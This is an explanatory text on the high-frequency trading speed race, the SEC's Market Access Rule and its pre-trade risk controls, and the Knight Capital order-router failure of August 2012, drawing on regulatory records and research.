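The theory of the arms race predicts that a firm must keep up with its rivals' speed, not just buy a fast enough system and stop there, because the first to arrive takes the trade. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, using records from Sweden's financial regulator. The records identified the firm behind each trade on every venue, which few researchers have been able to see. The sample covered 25 large Swedish stocks from January 2010 to December 2014 and 16 international firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders or as low-latency traders of their own money.

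The researchers measured a firm's latency by looking for cases in which someone traded against one of its waiting orders and the firm then sent an order that executed in the same stock, on the same venue, within a second. They measured the time between the two trades and used the 0.1 percentile of these times as the firm's latency for that month. They compared the effect of this latency on revenue with the effect of the firm's rank.

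Rank mattered more. Faster firms earned more on average, but once the calculation took account of whether a firm was the fastest or among the five fastest, its latency in microseconds no longer had a statistically significant effect. Their estimates, which also allow for differences in the firms' trading styles, imply the following revenues from these 25 stocks (the dollar figures use the exchange rate at the end of 2014):

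| Speed rank in the month | Revenue per day (kronor) | Approximate dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fastest | 50,984 | $6,500 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 | $3,400 |
| Outside the top five | 10,894 | $1,400 |

The fastest firm made more money because it captured more trades, not because it earned noticeably more on each krona it traded. It had to keep getting faster to stay in front. The leader's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the next four firms almost caught up. New entrants tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market.

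A fast firm may also have better engineers or strategies, so the link between speed rank and revenue does not prove that speed raised revenue. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms with computers in its data centre. Three firms rose in the speed ranking after an upgrade and four fell. Revenue grew in both groups, but more among the firms that had risen. With only seven cases, the researchers call the result suggestive.

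Revenue alone does not show how much a firm gained from being fastest, because that firm may also have spent the most on speed. The researchers examined the public accounts of five trading firms and found that fixed costs, including technology, made up only 15% to 30% of total costs and were not a larger share of revenue in the firms that earned more. The leaders therefore probably kept much of their advantage as profit, though company-wide accounts cannot show whether a particular upgrade in Stockholm paid for itself.

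The Swedish results are less extreme than the simplest version of the theory predicts. In the earlier five-firm example, a firm with a tiny lead wins every race and the others make nothing. In Sweden, firms outside the top five still took in about a fifth as much as the leader, so some firms may have businesses that do not depend on winning races.

### Firms that did not join the race

Even among high-frequency traders, only about half reacted at close to the fastest speeds. The average latency of the 16 firms in the Swedish data stayed at around 25 milliseconds for all five years. One firm near the slow end took half a second at its quickest, longer than the volunteers needed to press their button. Only about half of the exchange members concerned took up the 2012 upgrade as soon as it was available. Baron and colleagues suggest that the slower firms may have used their computing power to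 analyse information instead of competing to be first.

Long-term investors had even less reason to race. An investor who plans to hold a share for ten years gains almost nothing by buying it 79 microseconds sooner. These investors also benefited from other firms' automation. GAO found that large investors' trading costs fell by 30% to 53% after the switch to decimal prices, though the weak stock market may have contributed. Some told GAO that they had become more patient about completing large orders and still used full-service brokers to find buyers or sellers. Some used NYSE floor brokers more often for large orders in less heavily traded stocks, because those brokers knew more about who might want to trade.

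Block traders, who buy and sell very large amounts at once, care more about secrecy than speed. Many turned to crossing networks, electronic venues that match large buyers with large sellers without showing their orders to anyone else. According to the SEC, the average trade on some of these networks was as large as 50,000 shares in 2009, compared with under 300 on public markets. Customers accept that an order may wait a long time and find no match, in return for not moving the price.

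Some floors survived too. In the mid-2010s, floor trading accounted for over 26% of the volume on the NYSE's two options exchanges, Markets Media reported. At the time of the 2020 closure, floor brokers handled about a third of the orders that reached the NYSE's stock market, though they did not necessarily negotiate those trades in person. The floor trader in Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013) had already switched to a handheld computer, although some negotiation continued, especially over the shares of small companies.

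Firms could also use fast systems without building them, by sending orders through another broker or renting space and network links. Some Nasdaq market makers instead stopped trading with their own money and matched customers' orders for a commission, which was less risky but often less profitable. Others sold their businesses or closed. On the Philadelphia Stock Exchange, the number of specialist firms fell from 20 in 1999 to three in 2004.

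The pressure to hand decisions to programs was strongest in arbitrage on public prices and in quoting the best prices for heavily traded stocks. Firms could not compete in either by hand, so they had to automate or leave. Brokers carrying out routine orders faced pressure from costs, since a person could still do the work but a program did it for perhaps a fifth of the price. Investors deciding what to own, and traders seeking a partner for a large block, could remain slow, although most used programs at some stage. Even the fastest firms could limit their programs and still compete, but automated checks take time, which gave some traders a reason to look for brokers who would let them trade without checks.

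## Unfiltered access and the Market Access Rule

With unfiltered access, customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's identification code but without the broker's checks. The broker was legally responsible for every trade, yet it might not know what the customer was doing. When the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, it noted that some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had adequate controls.

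Customers wanted unfiltered access because checks slowed their orders, according to *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment*, a 2010 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The consulting firm Aite Group estimated that the typical delay over the whole connection was 4 to 8 milliseconds with ordinary direct market access, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite*. The SEC expected the new controls to add roughly 200 to 500 microseconds to orders that had previously gone unchecked. Even 200 microseconds could decide a race, since the average winner in the 2015 London data was 79 microseconds ahead.

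Brokers had reasons to agree. Exchanges charged lower fees to members that traded more, so a broker could earn a discount by pooling many customers' orders under its own code. A broker that insisted on checks could lose a fast customer, along with its commissions and perhaps the discount.

A broker that insisted on checks lost business immediately but might never need them to prevent a disaster. Other firms also shared the benefit, because brokers settle trades through a clearinghouse whose members pay into a common fund that covers losses if one of them fails. Some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risk, but the SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it.

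Firms sometimes removed their own trade limits to make trading faster. MF Global, a futures broker, had done this on part of its system. In February 2008 one of its traders lost $141.5 million in unauthorised overnight trading on a terminal meant for major customers. The Chicago Fed reported that the missing limits were one of several weaknesses.

### The 38% estimate

Aite Group estimated in 2009 that 38% of US stock trading by volume went through unfiltered access, and 50% through sponsored access of all kinds, including unfiltered. Earlier that year, a Nasdaq executive had said that sponsored access might exceed 15% of Nasdaq's volume, a much lower figure, though one exchange may not be representative of the whole market. The SEC quoted all three figures in its proposal and asked the public for the actual share of unfiltered trading, so the 38% is best read as a rough estimate.

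### Errors before the rule

The proposal gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 unchecked orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Real errors had already caused serious losses:

- In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The Associated Press reported that the mistake would cost the firm at least $225 million.
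- In September 2008 erroneous orders from a single firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93%. Nasdaq cancelled many of the trades.
- In 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close.

The Chicago Fed also describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who did not work with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise what had happened. The head of the Eurex exchange told the story at a conference and did not name the firm.

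The SEC presented its examples as failures of market access in general. In the Mizuho case, the firm's own trader made a typing mistake, which a ban on unfiltered access alone would not have prevented. The SEC therefore proposed controls on all orders.

### Why the rule had to bind every broker

Before 2010, the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had mostly offered advice on controls. Nasdaq had just obtained approval for a stricter rule, but it covered only trading on Nasdaq. While standards differed between markets, an exchange or broker that tightened its controls risked losing business to one that had not.

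A rule for all brokers and all markets removes that risk. A customer can no longer escape the checks by changing brokers. Registering as a broker-dealer and joining an exchange does not avoid them either, because the rule also covers a firm's own trading. Brokers had been in a similar position to the five trading firms in the earlier example. Any broker that adopted the standard alone would have been at a disadvantage, but the SEC could impose it on all of them.

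Brokers could still compete on how quickly they performed the checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers. It reports that some brokers advertised the speed of their checks, and warns that some might weaken them to save time. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce latency. The interviews covered futures as well as shares, so not every firm was subject to the SEC's rule.

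### Who must comply

The final rule closely follows the proposal. It binds every broker-dealer with market access. Under paragraph (a) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), that includes a broker-dealer that runs an ATS and lets customers who are not broker-dealers trade on it directly. The SEC had estimated in its proposal that 1,295 broker-dealers had market access, of which 1,095 were exchange members and 200 only subscribed to an ATS.

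A broker that sends all its orders through another broker is outside the rule, and the broker with market access must do the checking. This follows from the SEC staff's reading of the rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The staff's answers have no legal force, and the commissioners have neither approved nor rejected them.

The staff also confirm that the rule applies to market makers' quotes, since a quote is a firm offer to trade. A market maker must therefore check each new quote before it reaches the exchange, and its controls should stop its system from flooding the market with quotes by mistake. The rule generally does not cover futures contracts, even when the same firm trades them alongside shares.

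Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker must establish, document and maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. This wording allows for differences between firms. *A Return to Modesty*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that a broker serving individual investors may need different controls from one serving high-frequency traders.

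Rule 15c3-5 has a narrow exception for brokers that pass orders from one exchange to another to comply with Rule 611, which protects the best displayed prices. Another broker has already checked those orders, so the routing broker has to screen them only for errors and duplicates.

### Limits on money and mistakes

Paragraph (c) lists the controls. To limit financial exposure, a broker must set a maximum for each customer and for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed it. The staff generally call a customer's limit a "credit threshold" and the limit on the broker's own account a "capital threshold". Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example by industry or by individual stock.

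A broker can divide a customer's limit among exchanges, as long as the parts add up to no more than the total. With a $50 million limit, it might allow $20 million on each of two exchanges and $10 million on a third. The broker then doesn't have to add up orders across all three before each trade, but the customer may hit the limit on one exchange while still having room on the others.

The broker must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. It can apply these tests to single orders or to a group sent within a short time. A comparison with the current market price would have caught Mizuho's order, but not the 120,000 sensibly priced orders in the SEC's example. Only a test for duplicates, a limit on orders over a short period or the financial threshold could catch those. The rule does not define a "short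 period" or specify how far an order's price may be from the market price.

Other controls concern compliance with trading rules. Before sending an order, the broker must check that it complies with any legal requirement that applies at that point, such as a ban on trading during a halt. The broker must also block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade. It must restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and ensure that its surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately. WilmerHale notes that the staff do not have to examine those reports immediately for fraud or manipulation.

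### How a check works

The rule does not prescribe a sequence, but a broker's program could carry out the main checks like this:

1. Reject the order if the broker has not approved the person or account that sent it.
2. Reject it if a trading rule forbids it, for example because trading in the stock has stopped.
3. Reject it if its price is too far from the market or its size is too large.
4. Reject it if it appears to duplicate an earlier order or if too many orders have arrived within a short time.
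5. Add the value of the trader's filled positions, open orders and new order. Reject the new order if the total exceeds the trader's limit.
6. Otherwise, send the order and add it to the open orders. Update the totals whenever an order trades or the trader cancels it.

The financial test in step 5 is a single comparison. Let *F* be the value of filled positions, *O* the value of open orders, *n* the value of the new order and *T* the limit. The program rejects the order if:

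*F* + *O* + *n* > *T*

Suppose a trader with a $50 million limit has bought $15 million of shares and has open orders to buy another $30 million. The trader sends an order for $10 million more. If all the orders are filled, the total will be $55 million, so the program must reject the new order. The largest order it could accept is $5 million.

| | Control that counts open orders | Control that ignores them |
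|---|---:|---:|
| Filled positions | $15 million | $15 million |
| Open orders | $30 million | Not counted |
| New order | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $55 million | $25 million |
| Result with a $50 million limit | Reject | Accept |

The control that doesn't count open orders would also accept a second $10 million order, and a third, because its total does not rise until an order trades. A fast program could send hundreds of orders before the first trade report came back. The SEC said in its proposal that brokers should measure exposure by orders entered, because waiting for trades would be too slow.

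The final rule allows a broker, in appropriate cases, to use a reasonable risk model to count open orders at less than their full value, since many will never trade. In the example, a model that counted all unfilled orders at 87.5% of their value would give a total of exactly $50 million and let the new order through. WilmerHale adds that a broker using such a model should monitor its accuracy.

The program must also stop the order before it enters the market. Some firms asked whether they could send an excessive order and cancel it immediately, or scramble it so that the exchange could not process it. The SEC's staff rejected both ideas because the order might trade before the cancellation arrived, and scrambled orders could cause problems for the exchange.

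According to the staff, only orders in securities sent to an exchange or ATS have to count towards the limit. The broker should consider the trader's futures and its trades with off-exchange dealers when it sets the limit, but those trades need not reduce the amount available. A trader in the example could therefore have large futures losses while the program still allowed orders for another $5 million of shares.

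When a trader reaches the limit, the broker may raise it only after considering whether an increase is appropriate, following its procedures and recording the reasons. The proposal suggested warning traders at a lower level so that they could slow down before the program began rejecting orders.

### Who controls the controls

Paragraph (d) requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. If a customer could change its own limit, it would be policing itself, and the broker would still be liable for the customer's trades.

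The broker can get the software from an exchange or a technology company instead of writing it, provided the supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust the settings. The broker must investigate both the product and the supplier's independence, and the staff say that a supplier's assurances are not enough, even if the supplier is an exchange. The equipment can be on the customer's premises, but the broker would then need to watch closely for interference. If the broker uses separate products at different exchanges, it must coordinate them.

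A broker with market access may hand over some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker-dealer and knows the investor behind the order better. For example, the other firm may know better whether the investor is allowed to trade a certain stock. The two firms need a written contract, and the broker with market access remains responsible. It can never hand over the financial limits.

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls regularly, fix any problems promptly and examine its market access business at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate in its records and does not have to file it with the SEC. The agency estimated in its proposal that certification would take a chief executive five hours a year. Paragraph (f) lets the SEC exempt a broker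 if that would serve the public interest and protect investors.

### From microseconds to nanoseconds

Once every broker had to run checks, suppliers competed to make them faster. Many turned to FPGAs, the configurable chips that trading firms already used to speed up their strategies. In September 2012, an executive at one supplier, Fixnetix, said in *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk* (Flanagan, 2012) that firms no longer had to choose between speed and risk controls.

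The available figures show a large fall:

| Type of access or check | Reported delay |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary direct market access before the rule | 4 to 8 milliseconds |
| Expected addition to unfiltered orders, 2010 | 200 to 500 microseconds |
| Lime Brokerage's checks, each way | Under 250 nanoseconds |
| NanoSpeed's FPGA checks | Under 60 nanoseconds |

The Lime figure comes from A-Team Insight's *Lime Brokerage Rolls LimeDirect Pre-Trade Risk; Minimises Latency, Shuns FPGA Technology*, and the NanoSpeed figure from WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*. Lime said it had avoided FPGAs because they made its code harder to change and maintain. Both figures come from the suppliers themselves, and the products may perform different checks, so this is not a fair comparison. Still, 60 nanoseconds is less than a three-thousandth of the smallest delay the SEC had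 expected.

Shortly before the rule took effect, WatersTechnology warned in *Are FPGAs the Miracle Cure?* that the chips used for fast checks were expensive to buy and run.

The delay may have helped other investors, at least at first. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* studied the period around 30 November 2011, when brokers had to start applying the credit and capital limits. It concludes that the checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Market makers then had more time to update their quotes, lost less to better-informed traders and passed the whole saving on to investors.

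The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* reports results for 120 US stocks over about four months. Among trades against newly posted best quotes, the share that came 100 to 400 microseconds after the quote appeared fell by about 2.3 percentage points, while the share that took over 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. The appendix also describes two tests for other explanations. The same comparison around 30 November 2012 showed no similar improvement, so the time of year is an unlikely cause. Trading conditions also improved relative to those for comparable Canadian stocks.

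In the model of Budish and colleagues, slowing every trader equally leaves the spread unchanged. The study's result therefore suggests that the checks mainly slowed the traders who attacked quotes, not the market makers. The result is weaker evidence about the market today, since the difference in speed between checked and unchecked orders may now be too small to have the same effect.

### Objections to the cost

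Some traders expected the uneven delay and thought it unfair. According to Markets Media, Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, told a conference that broker-dealers would trade faster than their customers. Brokers had to check their own orders too, but they could build those checks into their trading systems, while a customer depended on whatever its broker provided. Faster products have probably weakened this objection. *Sponsored Access Regulation and Market Fairness* (Smith, 2010) suggested more generally that the proposed ban might go too far.

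In its proposal, the SEC estimated that brokers would together spend $102.6 million to comply with the rule and another $101.1 million a year afterwards, or nearly $80,000 per firm in each case. It estimated the technology cost at about $270,000 for a firm that had to build a system from nothing and about $40,000 for one that could improve an existing system. The SEC acknowledged that the expense could be a greater burden for small and medium-sized brokers, although it counted only 21 small firms among those affected.

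The total depends heavily on the SEC's assumption that 95% of firms would need only improvements to existing systems. In 2011 three industry groups asked for more time, saying that many brokers still lacked the required credit and capital controls and that building them could be complicated. The SEC delayed that part of the rule by four and a half months (Federal Register, 2011). Adding a missing control may still count as improving an existing system, but the request suggests that the original estimate was too low.

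### Who chooses the limit

The rule requires a limit but doesn't specify the amount, which the SEC's staff leave to the firm's "reasonable business judgment". The firm should be able to explain why it chose the amount, how that amount meaningfully restricts the possible loss, and how it checks that the limit is still suitable. When setting a limit for a customer, the firm should consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns.

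A single official limit for all firms would hardly work, since one that suits a small hedge fund would stop a large market maker within minutes of the market's opening. But a firm that chooses its own limit has a reason to set it high. A limit that is too low blocks profitable trades and annoys customers, while the danger of a high one may stay hidden for years.

The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sends orders worth $6 million a second. A $50 million limit would stop it in a little over eight seconds. A $1 billion limit would take nearly three minutes, longer than the two-minute delay the SEC used to illustrate the danger of having no checks. A firm with either limit would have a pre-trade limit in place, so a regulator has to judge whether the amount is reasonable.

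Firms wanted more guidance on such judgments. In the Chicago Fed's interviews, people at every kind of firm said they looked to regulators to set out good practice and monitor whether firms followed it. A decade after the rule took effect, the lawyers Bashur and Eckert (2021) complained in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* that firms had to learn its meaning from enforcement cases and scattered guidance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* summarizes problems its examiners have found, including unreasonable capital thresholds for firms' own trading desks and unreasonable credit limits for their customers.

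## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital had limits on some of its positions when its order router failed, but it had not connected them to the router, so the router could trade far beyond them. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's order of October 2013, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings.

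Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. SMARS, the router that failed, accounted for about 1% or more of all such trading.

### Old code on one server

In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in SMARS, but left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it.

While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This accidentally disabled the counter in Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, so it did not notice the fault.

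The fault did no harm for seven years. Knight then changed SMARS so that its customers could take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for individual investors' orders that the NYSE planned to start on 1 August 2012. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. An order flagged "yes" would go to the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server had the old code.

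Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

### From 8:01 to 10:15

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when a Knight system began sending a group of employees automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them later to diagnose the fault either.

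When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent one child order after another regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in the "33 Account". This account held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, so senior staff could not quickly tell where the new position had come from. The technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market.

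One of their attempts made matters worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which brought back the old code and Power Peg with it. Orders carrying the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too:

| | Seven servers at the opening | Eighth server | Seven servers after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in use | New | Old | Old |
| What the flag started | Retail programme | Power Peg | Power Peg |
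| Did child orders stop when the parent order was full? | Yes | No | No |

Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012).

### The trades and the loss

SMARS had been trying to fill 212 small orders from individual investors. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks instead. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74 stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own, which left it with short positions. Spread over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the totals give these average rates:

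| | Total | Average per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trades | Over 4 million | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, long and short added together | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million | $170,000 |

For each customer order, Knight made about 19,000 trades and exchanged nearly 1.9 million shares.

The loss per second is only an average, since much of the loss became final when Knight closed the positions. Popper (2012) reported the day after the failure that Knight had lost $440 million selling the shares it had bought by accident. Its own trading had moved prices against it. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks during the 45 minutes, and the prices of those stocks moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and some got better ones.

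### What a working limit would have done

Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, which meant that its long and short positions together should not exceed that amount, but no program enforced the limit. At the average rate at which the unwanted positions grew, they would have reached $2 million in about 0.8 seconds, so a limit linked to order entry could have stopped the router in roughly a second.

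This estimate assumes that the positions grew at a constant rate. They probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was at fault, but even at a tenth of the average rate they would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. The estimate also assumes that the account was empty at the opening and that the limit counted only completed trades. Trading would have stopped sooner if the account had already held positions, or if the limit had included open orders, which the SEC expected brokers to count.

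A firm with a tenth of the market could not have run its whole business under a $2 million limit, so any threshold for the whole firm would have been much higher. The table shows how long the router would have taken to add various amounts to Knight's exposure at the average rate. It also shows the loss if that had grown in proportion:

| Unwanted positions before the limit stops trading | Time | Loss in proportion |
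|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |

A smaller position would probably have moved prices less, so the losses might have been lower than these figures. Even with a very loose automatic limit, the firm would have lost a lot of money, but not enough to threaten its survival.

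### The controls Knight lacked

Knight had checks at several earlier points, including the system through which customers sent orders, but these could not catch the fault because the customers' orders were sound. Knight also limited the price of child orders to within 9.5% of the best quote at the time SMARS received the parent order. This limit did not cover orders, like these, that Knight had received before the opening and meant for the opening auction. Even if it had, it would not have limited the number of orders.

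The SEC matched the missing controls to paragraphs of the Market Access Rule:

| What Knight lacked | Paragraph | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A capital threshold for the whole firm that could block orders | (c)(1)(i) | SMARS went on trading however large the position became |
| A check on orders just before they left SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered it | (c)(1)(ii) | Child orders continued after the customers' orders were complete |
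| Adequate procedures for installing code, dealing with unused code and responding to incidents | (b) | Nobody caught the missed server or the broken counter, and staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A complete written description of its controls | (b) | Reviewers had to correct the document before they could assess the controls |
| An adequate review of whether the controls were effective | (e)(1) | Reviewers did not consider what a fault in SMARS could do |
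| A valid certificate from the chief executive | (e)(2) | None on the day itself |

Instead of an automatic threshold, Knight relied on PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had taken place. PMON gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. During heavy trading, its figures lagged and became inaccurate. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much.

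The SEC also found that Knight had broken two rules on short selling by labelling short sales as ordinary sales and by not making sure that it could borrow the shares.

### A review that counted controls

Knight's compliance department had started to assess the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011. The department and colleagues from the business and technology units concluded that Knight complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS failed, or that PMON could not block an order. Later reviews missed the same problems.

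The written description was also incomplete. A draft from September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders. Knight did not add another desk, which acted as a lead market maker, to the description until July 2012, even though that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

Knight had already had a warning from an earlier failure at the same desk. One weekend in October 2011, the firm used test data in a disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning the desk's system was still using that data to produce quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit,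 said brokers must ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him believed that they were certifying compliance. The correct wording would not have helped much, because the certificate would then have been false. Certification makes a chief executive responsible for the controls, but it adds little protection if the reviews behind it are poor.

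### Was it obvious only afterwards?

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), written by a web operations engineer, argues against reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rule, and a list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. For instance, the order does not explain why the warnings went out as e-mails rather than urgent alerts. Aviation has an investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, that is separate from its regulator, but electronic trading had no equivalent.

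The engineer is particularly persuasive about the removal of the new code. When a system fails just after an update, returning to the last version that worked is a normal response, and Knight's staff did not know that the old version contained the fault. The 97 e-mails may also look more damning now than they did that morning, since engineers receive many automatic messages that require no action.

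Kitchen Soap also suggests that regulators judge whether controls are "reasonable" by whether an accident follows. This objection is weaker for the capital threshold, and Kitchen Soap skips that section of the order as having little value for explanation or prevention. The rule had required an automatic threshold since November 2011, and Knight had been without one for eight months before anything went wrong with SMARS. The threshold also did not depend on anyone predicting the fault, because a program can add up positions regardless of why they are growing.

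### Who bore the loss

Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC kept to the rules it had tightened after the Flash Crash, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reported that the NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled some trades in only six of them. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" across the market. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she said that clear rules on cancelling trades and new trading halts for individual stocks had limited the damage.

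Knight therefore had to bear the loss itself, which it first estimated at $440 million before tax. It had made $59 million before tax in the first half of the year and held $365 million in cash at the end of June, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012). In the same filing, the company acknowledged substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. By the third quarter Knight put the loss at $461.1 million, including related costs, which is why accounts of the episode give different figures.

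Besides the loss itself, Knight faced a shortage of cash that threatened its ability to operate, because customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it, as Knight Capital Group (2012) explained when it announced a rescue. Citadel, a competitor in market making, offered a $500 million loan on 5 August. Knight turned it down, ABI reported, and took $400 million from investors led by the investment bank Jefferies. In return, the investors received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company, at $1.50 a share.

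Knight stated that its brokerage businesses had at all times met their net capital requirements (the minimum cushion of liquid assets a broker must hold), but the SEC's order refers to "significant net capital problems" without giving details.

The rescue did not bring all the business back. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% from July to August. On 1 July 2013 Knight combined with Getco, another algorithmic trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital hit by losses* reported that the two firms made a combined loss of $103.7 million in the second quarter, which it attributed to the cost of the merger.

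In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost. It also censured Knight and required it to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed software, limited its exposure and responded to incidents. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. The fine probably added little to Knight's incentive to improve, because the firm had already nearly failed. It may have mattered more to other brokers, who could now see which missing controls the SEC would treat as violations.

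### Did the race for speed cause it?

Knight changed its software so that its customers could use a new NYSE programme, which arose from competition on price rather than speed. The NYSE wanted to win back some of the individual investors' orders that went to wholesalers such as Knight. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012) approved the programme, which let trading firms offer individual investors a price at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public quote. Only those investors' orders could trade at that price.

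The SEC later found that Knight had made a change that let its customers join the exchange's new system. This does not support Fortune's guess, published the day after the failure, that Knight had been trying to get around that system.

The deadline may have contributed. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, only 29 days before it began. Until then firms could not be sure that it would go ahead, because in February the SEC had opened proceedings to decide whether to reject it. Exchanges were also changing their rules often. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the NYSE had made 35 changes that year and Nasdaq 93. Christopher Nagy, who advised firms on trading systems, told Gandel that the pace had to slow to give people time to test.

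But Knight had known about the plan for much longer than four weeks. The NYSE applied for approval in October 2011, and NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012) shows that the technical specifications were dated 26 January 2012. Exchange officials told Gandel that several firms, including Knight, had tested the system successfully earlier in the year. Knight's rivals faced the same date and do not appear to have had similar trouble.

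The law did not fix the date either. An earlier SEC notice with the same title shows that the exchange had proposed to start within 90 days of approval, which would have allowed it to wait until 1 October. Its parent company, NYSE Euronext, announced 1 August instead. A later start would have given Knight more time, but Knight would still have had to check its servers to find the one it had missed. It had also lacked a capital threshold since the previous November, and a few extra weeks would not have changed that. The deadline helps explain when the fault appeared, but hardly explains the size of the loss.

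Machine speed better explains the size of the loss. No group of people could have made 1,480 mistaken trades a second. If SMARS had traded at a tenth of its actual rate for the same 45 minutes, the proportional loss would have been about $46 million, which Knight could have survived. But the loss also depended on how long Knight left the router connected, and 45 minutes is a long time even for people. Had Knight disconnected it after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million.

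SMARS, Knight's order router, was fast, but Knight was not using it to beat rivals to outdated quotes, and the SEC did not find that Knight had left out checks to save time. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have added a tiny delay, which would have mattered little to someone buying a few hundred shares from home. The speed race may have contributed indirectly by helping to make very fast systems standard across the industry, but that does not show that competition forced Knight to trade without controls.

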